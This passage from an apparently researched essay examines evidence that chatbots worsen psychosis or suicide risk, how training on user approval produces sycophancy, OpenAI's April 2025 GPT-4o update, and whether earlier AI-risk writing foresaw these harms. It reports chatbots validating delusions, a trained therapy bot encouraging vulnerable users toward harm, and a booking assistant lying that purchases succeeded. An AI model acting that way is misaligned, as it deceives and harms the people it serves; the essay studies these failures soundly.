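or nearly 200 a day, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a *Wall Street Journal* count of at least seven suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Seven deaths, or even 700, would show nothing about cause without further evidence, because far more users than that would have died anyway.

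It is also unsurprising that some of the people who died had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. If only one in a hundred of those 72,000 people told ChatGPT about their intentions, 720 families a year could find such a conversation on a phone or laptop.

This arithmetic doesn't show that the chatbot is harmless either. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, but the increase wouldn't be noticeable in the total. The expected total is a rough guess because users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. A rate of 8 per 100,000 would put it at 64,000 instead of about 72,000. The total also combines harm with help. If ChatGPT dissuaded 1,000 people from suicide and drove 700 others to it, deaths would fall by 300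 even though it had caused 700.

### Timing and transcripts

Evidence about whether chatbots cause harm has to come from individual cases or from comparisons between groups. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a patient. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and ADHD but had never had psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

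She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information about her brother and urging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. It also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging, and later wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours afterwards she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

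The order of events fits the idea that the chatbot contributed, and the transcript strengthens the case. Pierre and colleagues contrast Ms. A with patients who believe that the television is sending them messages, because the chatbot helped form her delusion. But she had also gone without sleep, was taking a prescription stimulant, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Any of these might have contributed, and the transcript cannot show what she would have believed that night without a chatbot.

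Ms. A's relapse makes it harder to tell whether ChatGPT caused her delusions. To judge whether a drug causes a side effect, doctors often check whether the symptom clears up when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it. Ms. A's delusions cleared up in hospital and came back three months later, after she had resumed using ChatGPT. But she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this suggests the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal.

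It is harder to tell whether chatbot use came before an illness when the illness develops slowly. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. They found thousands of messages with a chatbot on her phone, starting three months earlier. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings and, when she asked about past lives, had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week. Schizophrenia and related illnesses usually begin with a period of milder symptoms, so the illness may have begun before the chats even if the chats started months before the first hospital visit.

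Transcripts are weaker evidence when the alleged harm is that someone confided in a chatbot instead of in other people. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. According to NPR, which received the log of nearly 1,800 pages from her mother, neither her parents, her best friend nor her human therapist knew how bad things were. The log doesn't show whether she would have confided in any of them without the chatbot.

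### Dose and model updates

If chatbots cause psychosis, heavier use should generally carry a higher risk. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25. A screening questionnaire suggested that 28% had a raised risk of psychosis. They were no more likely than the others to have tried generative AI, but their odds of using it intensively, for example several times a day, were 1.7 to 2.6 times as high. They were also more likely to think of a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner.

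But the survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first. The longer trials of emotional dependence randomly assigned people to different chatbots, but the participants were mostly healthy and the trials did not measure psychosis.

A change of model could provide better evidence of cause, because a company may replace the chatbot for everyone while users' illnesses and circumstances stay much the same. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 date from after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. That period makes up only 57% of the study, so cases became more frequent. However, more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had probably become more alert to the problem. The notes identify the product as ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases.

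OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025 cut unwanted replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. If the earlier replies had been driving many users into crisis, the share of users with signs of crisis should have fallen over the following months. OpenAI has the data to check this, and could make the same comparison for the over-agreeable GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Outsiders have only one set of estimates of that share, from October 2025. A second set might mislead, since the company says later measurements may not be directly comparable.

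### The objection that these people were already ill

The Vanderbilt records lend some support to sceptics who argue that the chatbot was merely present while an illness ran its course. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Yet 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among patients whose notes mentioned only neutral uses of AI. Someone with a long history of depression or anxiety can still become psychotic for the first time.

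People whose accounts mention no earlier mental illness may still have been vulnerable. Only a third of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed mentioned such an illness, but a short account could easily leave out other vulnerabilities that Pierre and colleagues list, such as a family history of psychosis, recent trauma and heavy use of caffeine or cannabis.

The usual reply is that worsening an illness is also a harm. A driver who knocks down a man with brittle bones has injured him, even if someone else would only have been bruised. Torous imagines two patients who show when this reply applies. One is already developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot he would probably have fallen ill anyway, with a delusion about something else. The other has a mental illness that she manages well, but a chatbot harms her by keeping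 her up night after night with a pretend romance, so that she sleeps less and sees fewer people.

A chatbot could also harm someone whose illness was inevitable, by bringing the illness on earlier or by changing what the person did while ill. Torous mentions a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin. Even if he would have been ill without the chatbot, he might not have gone to Windsor.

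So the objection defeats the claim that chatbots commonly make healthy people psychotic, for which there is little evidence, but not the claim that they make people who are already ill worse. However, *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the published cases can't establish that chatbots either cause psychosis or worsen it. The transcripts make worsening plausible, and I think it is likely in a case like Ms. A's first episode, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

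### A study that could settle it

Several researchers want to follow patients over time and collect their chat logs, which would show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. But a person who is falling ill may start using a chatbot more before anyone notices a symptom, so the order of events would not be enough to show that the chatbot was the cause.

The most informative design would be a staggered release with random assignment. A company replacing a model with one it believed to be safer would switch randomly chosen groups of users on different dates. Independent researchers would match the accounts of consenting users to hospital records and death registers. Since chance would decide who switched first, any lasting difference in psychosis, suicide attempts or deaths between the groups would come from the model. Nobody would get a worse chatbot than the one already available,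 though some would wait longer for the better one.

At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000, such a trial would, by a standard calculation, need about 17 million people in each of two groups, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in deaths. It could be smaller if it measured hospital admissions for suicide attempts, which are more common than deaths, or included only users who had been psychotic before. Only a few companies have enough users to run the full-size trial, and they would be testing whether their own products cause deaths.

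This trial would compare two chatbots. To compare a chatbot with none, researchers would have to persuade thousands of people to give up AI for a year, and many would cheat or drop out. The results of either trial could not settle an individual lawsuit. If an older model had doubled the risk of psychosis, half of the cases among its users would have happened anyway, and the results would not show which half.

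## How training for approval can harm without intent

A trial comparing two chatbots might show that the older one did more harm, but it could not explain how a company that did not want to hurt its customers came to build it. Part of the explanation is that developers train chatbots on people's approval.

### From ratings to replies

In the reinforcement learning stage, developers adjust a chatbot towards replies that score highly, and these scores are called the reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's reward combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

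Suppose a man who has quarrelled with his sister asks a chatbot who was right. It could take his side or suggest that he owes her an apology. If raters prefer the supportive reply slightly more often, training rewards it and makes the model more likely to side with users in general, even if nobody decided that the chatbot should flatter people. Raters may well have this preference, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the agreeable chatbot more.

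*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, adds that training on such ratings blurs the line between comforting someone and endorsing what they believe. "That sounds frightening" and "you're right, they are watching you" may both please a frightened person, and a rater who sees only one reply doesn't know what happens a month later.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Developers often include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. In theory, the best balance between reward and penalty is

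new odds of an agreeable reply = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

where the reward gap is the difference in average reward between agreeable and candid replies, and β is the strength of the penalty. To take invented numbers, suppose raters approve of agreeable replies 65% of the time and candid ones 60%, a gap of 0.05, and the model starts out agreeable in 20% of its replies. With a strong penalty (β = 0.1), that share rises to 29%. With a weak one (β = 0.02), it rises to 75%, though the raters' preferences are exactly the same. Real training doesn't reach this balance exactly, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also links the drift towards agreement to a gap in average reward. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

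### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and changed its personality and helpfulness in five major updates over the next year. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing another version, which reached all users the next day. OpenAI later admitted that this version's replies flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and pushed them towards impulsive acts.

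The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, changes to memory, and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Since users sometimes favour agreeable replies, the thumbs data had probably made the shift worse. Memory had also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the signals, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

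OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and the group seemed to like it. This test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

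Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable numbers and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to delay a release.

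GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The developers had added examples that would normally draw too much agreement and trained the model not to agree excessively. Both rates come from prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT flatters people in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback.

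The April update cannot explain everything that families attribute to GPT-4o. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update. If GPT-4o contributed to his death, it did so before the update, and the rollback returned users to an earlier version.

### Sycophancy without ratings

Other stages of training can also make a model sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using versions their developers had released from each stage of training. After training on examples of good replies, and before any training on preferences, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished ones. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

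The examples of good replies may have mattered more because there were 7 to 43 times as many of them as preference examples, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues therefore place more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the training data, and less on users' preferences. But larger models already trained on people's preferences wrote many of the example replies, so approval may have shaped the small models indirectly. The study also can't show what happens when a company adds thumbs-up data from hundreds of millions of customers, as OpenAI did.

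A developer can also make a model more sycophantic by giving it a friendlier style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models tuned to sound warmer gave wrong answers more often, by about 8 percentage points on plain questions and about 11 points when the user had stated a belief about the answer.

### When a few users reward something different

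The example below divides users, treated so far as one group, into ordinary users (98%) and vulnerable ones (2%). The numbers are invented. A validating reply tells users they are right, whether or not they are.

| What the chatbot does | Approval from ordinary users | Approval from vulnerable users | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Validates only vulnerable users | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |
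| Validates everyone | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.606 |

A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets an overall approval score of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790. Validating only the vulnerable users changes the last term to 0.02 × 0.9 and raises the total to 0.802. Training that maximises approval therefore favours a chatbot that is honest with most people and tells vulnerable users what they want to hear, although nobody chose that outcome. The change would appear on a company's charts as a small improvement of 1.2 percentage points.

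The model can only do this if its input contains clues about who is vulnerable, but the clues need not be strong. With these numbers, validation gets more approval than honesty whenever the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 25%. That chance starts at 2%, so a way of writing that is about 17 times as common among vulnerable users as among others would raise it above 25%. Up to three-quarters of the people who wrote that way might not be vulnerable, and they would get the validating replies too.

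About five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a similar situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

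In one setting, people told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and approved when it encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to tell customers that it had bought their ticket when the purchase had failed.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. They also gave the chatbot a description of each user, which portrayed those 2% as gullible or too dependent on their therapist. After training, the chatbot encouraged the 2% in harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, and showed little sign of fading when the vulnerable group was even smaller. This agrees with the formula above, in which each message has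 its own balance of reward and penalty. If the text identifies the vulnerable users, the best-scoring reply to them does not depend on how rare they are.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% vulnerable users from the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on those tests. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets and started talking customers out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

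When the researchers had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply, so it is weak evidence of intent. Whether the trained tendency counts as a goal is a separate dispute. The experiment also provides little evidence about attachments that form over months, because conversations in the therapy setting lasted one exchange. When the team tried training over up to ten turns, the training became unstable.

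Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model cannot easily tell users apart in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users and varied how many of those users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault.

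Before this training, the model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. That rate rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users, and it did not change when there were none. The model still distinguished writers who were at fault from those who were not about as well as before, but it excused both groups more readily. Asking for honesty gave writers almost no protection, as the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who did not.

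When the training text stated each user's goal, however, the model excused at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others. So Williams and colleagues' result seems to depend on the clues a model has about what each user wants. Training on approval makes a model more lenient with everyone, including people who want the truth, when there are few clues, but it can lead the model to single out those who reward validation when the clues are clear.

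Real chatbots may do some of each. Most people don't say they want to be told they are right, but someone who has confided in a chatbot for months, with memory switched on, has given it many clues about what they want to hear. Neither team tested real users, and Zhang and colleagues' findings come mainly from one small model. They also tested six publicly released models trained for empathy, and five were more likely than the models they were built from to excuse writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those five also differ from their starting versions in other ways, so the comparison can't show that empathy training was the cause.

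### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A chatbot can also become less safe during a conversation, with no further training. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It wrote that in a long exchange "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

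This happens partly because the model continues text that includes its own earlier replies. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a known attack on chatbots, in which the attacker fills the input with examples of forbidden answers until the model produces one itself. A distressed user can do something similar by accident, since every reply that goes along with a false belief becomes another example for the model to follow.

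This was less of a problem when chatbots could use only short inputs. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so earlier messages dropped out after a handful of exchanges. GPT-4o could take in over 30 times as much text. Training may not have adapted to these longer conversations. Williams and colleagues trained unsafe behaviour mainly on short exchanges. If developers train safe behaviour the same way, they have less reason to expect it to last through hundreds of turns.

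Nicholls and colleagues tested whether long conversations make every model less safe. One researcher played Lee, a fictional user who was depressed and withdrawn, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took on a name and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave five models either none of this transcript, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by test messages on topics such as stopping medication or avoiding family. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety from 0 to 3.

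GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the conversation and 2.12 with all of it, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. The model denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but described itself as a mind that had emerged from its exchanges with Lee when given the full transcript. The researchers used the original release from May 2024, which was less sycophantic than later versions, so GPT-4o already had problems in long conversations before the April update.

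The same transcript made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant safer. Their replies often drew on the relationship in the transcript to help Lee step back from the belief, and took responsibility for earlier mistakes so that the change would not feel like a betrayal. Grok 4.1 Fast's replies were already risky without the transcript. A long conversation therefore doesn't have to weaken safeguards, and developers can train models whose replies improve as evidence of illness accumulates.

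Replays of real conversations give a less encouraging result. When Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 this way, each 100 earlier messages raised the share of replies showing delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the share discouraging harm by about the same amount. These changes remained after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the conversation. The results may differ from those of Nicholls and colleagues because Lee's transcript showed such obvious signs of illness, while real logs are messier and their warning signs may be far apart. Nicholls and colleagues also used a single fictional user and usually collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and message.

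OpenAI has tried several remedies. A week after its August 2025 statement, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before replying. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that by late October OpenAI was claiming more than 95% reliability in long, challenging conversations. Moore and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, a later model, show that the problem persisted, although they deliberately chose passages where an earlier chatbot had behaved badly.

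*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a further update meant to catch risks that emerge gradually. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests and do not show how many unsafe replies remain.

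### What the company chooses

Training on approval can produce sycophancy that nobody asked for, but the company chooses how to train. It decides whether to use thumbs-up data, how much weight to give it and how heavily to penalize the model for moving away from its starting version. In the first illustration, changing only that penalty raised the share of agreeable replies from 29% to 75%. OpenAI also chose to launch the April update after testers had raised doubts. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its launch process.

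Rewarding engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, is a separate choice from rewarding approval, since someone may like an answer and close the app at once. In describing its reward signals, OpenAI mentions whether users like the replies but not how long they stay. However, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the measures in its A/B tests. A company that picks the version people use most can favour engaging behaviour even if no reward signal measures it. In the chat logs of 19 users who reported harm, Moore and colleagues found that certain chatbot tactics were associated with conversations about twice as long. If those tactics helped to keep people talking, choosing versions by usage would tend to preserve them.

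Companies also have commercial reasons to train for users' approval. Williams and colleagues note that user feedback is free to collect and that optimising for satisfaction or engagement can increase use. The Decoder describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. The paper doesn't show that OpenAI meant to make anyone dependent, but it does show that OpenAI saw its product as competing with human contact, which makes it harder to dismiss the loss of users' other relationships as unforeseeable.

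After the April episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how it measures satisfaction. In the steering-vector trials, people came to like the relationship-seeking chatbot less over time but wanted its company more. Counting how many people came back would have rewarded this problem, though asking them whether they were satisfied might have revealed it.

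The GPT-5 announcement suggests that companies can give up some user approval for the sake of honesty. A company that knows its training makes a chatbot flatter users, and keeps that training because they come back, has made a choice, even if it didn't originally intend the flattery. The Raines' allegation of deliberate design goes further. Chat logs alone can't settle it, because deliberate design and careless training could produce the same replies. Records of how OpenAI set its rewards, and what its staff knew at the time, would be better evidence, whether or not a court finds the product defective.

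## What the two framings had predicted before the cases

Published writing about AI is easier to check for predictions than OpenAI's internal records, which might show what its own staff foresaw. By October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, several influential books and papers on the dangers of AI had been in print for years. If either framing had led people to expect that ordinary users would lose their friends or lose touch with reality because of a chatbot, there should be some sign of it in those texts.

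October 2024 is a rough cut-off, because a British teenager had already broken into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a chatbot's encouragement in 2021. Someone writing in 2024 may therefore have been reacting to events, which wasn't possible for someone writing in 2014 or 2019.

### What counts as foresight

A framing can predict harms to varying degrees. It excludes a harm if it implies that the harm will not happen. For example, the claim that chatbots hurt people only when a user means to hurt someone would be false if Adam Raine died as his parents describe.

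A framing allows for a harm if it is consistent with the harm but doesn't mention it. For example, the claim that new technologies have surprising social effects allows for chatbot delusions and for almost any other effect.

Listing a harm means naming it as something that might happen, as a pill leaflet names rare side effects. Listing a harm is more useful than only allowing for it, because a company can act on a list. But a long list is not wrong if most of the harms on it never occur.

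To predict a harm in the full sense, someone has to say how likely it is under stated conditions, for example that at least one in 10,000 regular users of companion chatbots will develop a delusion about the chatbot within a year. Such a forecast can turn out to be wrong, and so can a claim that rules out a harm. Someone who only says that a harm is possible, or includes it in a list of risks, has almost no chance of being wrong.

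### Why a later explanation earns less

In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1973) treated this kind of risk as the mark of good science. He described science as a set of research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when the facts don't fit. Since all programmes face awkward facts, Lakatos didn't count those against them, and asked instead whether a programme led to new facts. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return some seventy years later, and it did, after both men had died. Marxists, by contrast, explained why the first socialist revolution took place in backward Russia only after it had happened, according to Lakatos.

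The tool and agent framings each have a core claim about what AI is, but neither claim covers loneliness or flattery. Predicting the chatbot cases from either one takes an added assumption, such as that companies reward the replies users like, or that training leaves a model with a drive to please.

Not everyone agrees that it matters whether an explanation comes before or after the facts, since the facts are the same either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought predictions impress people because a hypothesis proposed before the facts usually has some other support, and that this support makes the hypothesis credible.

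A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, from the same entry, shows why many philosophers still give prediction some weight. One man records the results of 99 coin tosses, then predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. The second man's prediction of heads is much more convincing because he evidently has some reliable method, whereas the first has only recorded what he saw. On this view, predicting results in advance matters because it is evidence of a reliable method. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) calls this position weak predictivism and describes it as widely accepted.

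A successful prediction can also rule out overfitting. Measurements contain random error, so a curve that passes through every point on a graph fits the error as well as the pattern, and will do badly on the next point. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before she builds hers. If we can inspect both theories and measure how simple they are and how well they fit, it no longer matters that Penny made predictions and Annie didn't. If we can't, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory more.

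Anyone comparing the tool and agent framings is in the second position, because nobody can count the adjustable parameters in the statement that AI is a tool, or measure how closely "alien drives" fit a set of chat logs. A record of what people said before the cases is therefore one of the few checks available.

Dellsén also finds an advantage in accommodation, since nobody can manipulate data to fit a hypothesis that doesn't exist yet. Garcia's lawyers did not write her complaint to support anyone's theory of AI, though they had other reasons for choosing the facts they included. But by the time the Human Line Project began collecting accounts in August 2025, both camps were already arguing about what such cases meant.

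### The tool framing before October 2024

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and more than twenty colleagues, covers how attackers could use AI to threaten digital, physical and political security, for example through automated hacking, drones and targeted propaganda. One passage comes close to the chatbot cases. Brundage and his colleagues expected that convincing chatbots might win people's trust through longer conversations, but they were concerned with criminals using these chatbots to exploit that trust. Because the report is about attackers, they had no reason to ask whether such trust could hurt someone when no criminal was involved. The chatbot harms are consistent with the report, but it doesn't estimate how likely they were.

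Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) went further in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the Lawfare article that questioned the division into misuse and accidents. They objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. They gave the European railways before the First World War as an example of what this misses. On one reading, the railways' interlocking timetables pushed governments into all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to start the war even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

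They applied the same reasoning to a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. OpenAI's decision to launch the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease was similar in that staff gave more weight to signs that the product was doing well.

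Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a kind of harm that requires neither malicious intent nor a malfunction, and they asked whether AI would create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm. Their examples were nuclear deterrence, cyber conflict, monopoly, lost jobs and lost privacy. They wrote nothing about companionship, attachment or delusion. Their article allows for the chatbot harms more explicitly than the report on malicious use does, but it gave a reader in 2019 no reason to worry about chatbots in particular.

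The best evidence of foresight on the tool side is *AI Snake Oil*, a book by Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2024, a month before Garcia sued. Their guide to AI as Normal Technology cites it as one of the earlier discussions of such problems. This counts as listing, and they don't claim more for it.

Someone with the tool framing could have made a firmer forecast of trouble in 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The journalist Max Read (2025), in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, points out that psychiatrists had spent two decades documenting how social media can reinforce delusions, and that making users dependent was an established business practice in Silicon Valley. Read put these facts together and forecast trouble in August 2025.

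The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* six months after the first suit. The essay opens by rejecting the idea of AI as an agent in determining its own future. It lists eleven systemic harms, including entrenched bias, job losses, inequality, the erosion of social trust and mass surveillance. Emotional dependence and delusion aren't among them, although Garcia's suit was already public.

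This wasn't unusual. When Zuckerman argued in Prospect in June 2025 that AI is too strange to call normal, his example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. For about a day, Grok had answered unrelated questions with false claims about a genocide of white farmers in South Africa. Zuckerman didn't mention AI companions.

The essay made one firm forecast that bears on the chatbot cases. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The alleged harms don't refute this, because nobody has compared a chatbot with a skilled cult leader or swindler on the same people. But the forecast concerns how persuasive a chatbot is at its best, which may have been the wrong measure of the danger. A chatbot no more persuasive than a mediocre swindler could still do a lot of damage if it talked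 to a lonely man for six hours a night.

Narayanan and Kapoor now say that they don't expect to predict such things. They write in the guide that a technology's social effects come from complex interactions between the technology and people, and can't be predicted from the technology alone. They add that many risks widely thought imminent, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, have not materialised. They call the social impact of AI over the next three to five years "anyone's guess".

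This fits the rest of their view and may be right. But if no one can predict particular social effects, the chatbot cases cannot count strongly in favour of their theory. The guide sensibly concludes that institutions should prepare to respond quickly to harms they did not foresee.

### The agent framing before October 2024

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the agent framing for a wide readership. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was mainly concerned with systems far more capable than people. In one of his examples, an AI told to make us smile does so by paralysing our facial muscles. This faintly resembles a chatbot that learns to please users when its makers wanted it to help them, since both systems achieve a measurable stand-in for what people wanted. But Bostrom's AI does so by physically controlling people's bodies, and the example would probably not have made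 readers think of a teenager confiding in an app.

Bostrom also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because it understands that people would otherwise correct it, and acts on its goals only once it is strong. Someone who expected misaligned systems to follow this pattern would not have expected a weak system to visibly harm its users and its makers' reputation within a couple of years of its release. The argument covers only systems clever enough to see the advantage of hiding their goals, so it doesn't rule out clumsy harm from cruder ones, but it would be odd to cite that harm as support for the argument.

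In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and colleagues dealt with more ordinary systems. They used the word "accident" for unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated it with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and may learn to switch off its own vision. They were especially concerned about systems rewarded by a person, because such a system might gain by coercing or harming that person.

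ChatGPT's training on thumbs-up ratings is a system of this kind, so Amodei and colleagues had identified one of its weak points nine years before OpenAI's April 2025 update. But they expected the system to act on the person as it might act on any obstacle. A chatbot that gets a better rating by agreeing with someone hasn't coerced them, and the person may be grateful. The paper explains well how training can go wrong, and it would have helped a developer more than Bostrom's book. But its main problems don't include harm to an individual's beliefs and friendships.

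The computer scientist Stuart Russell came closest, in *Human Compatible* (2019), when he described the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximise clicks. Russell argued that an algorithm can get more clicks by changing what people like than by just showing them what they already like, because people with more predictable preferences are easier to supply with things they will click on. He suggested that people with more extreme views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm can gain by moving users towards extremes. This can happen without the algorithm understanding what a person is and without anyone wanting the result.

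Much of this carries over to chatbots, where a company trains a system on a crude measure of satisfaction and the system changes a user's mind in ways the company did not ask for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found something similar when they trained a chatbot on simulated users' approval, though they published in November 2024, shortly after the first suit.

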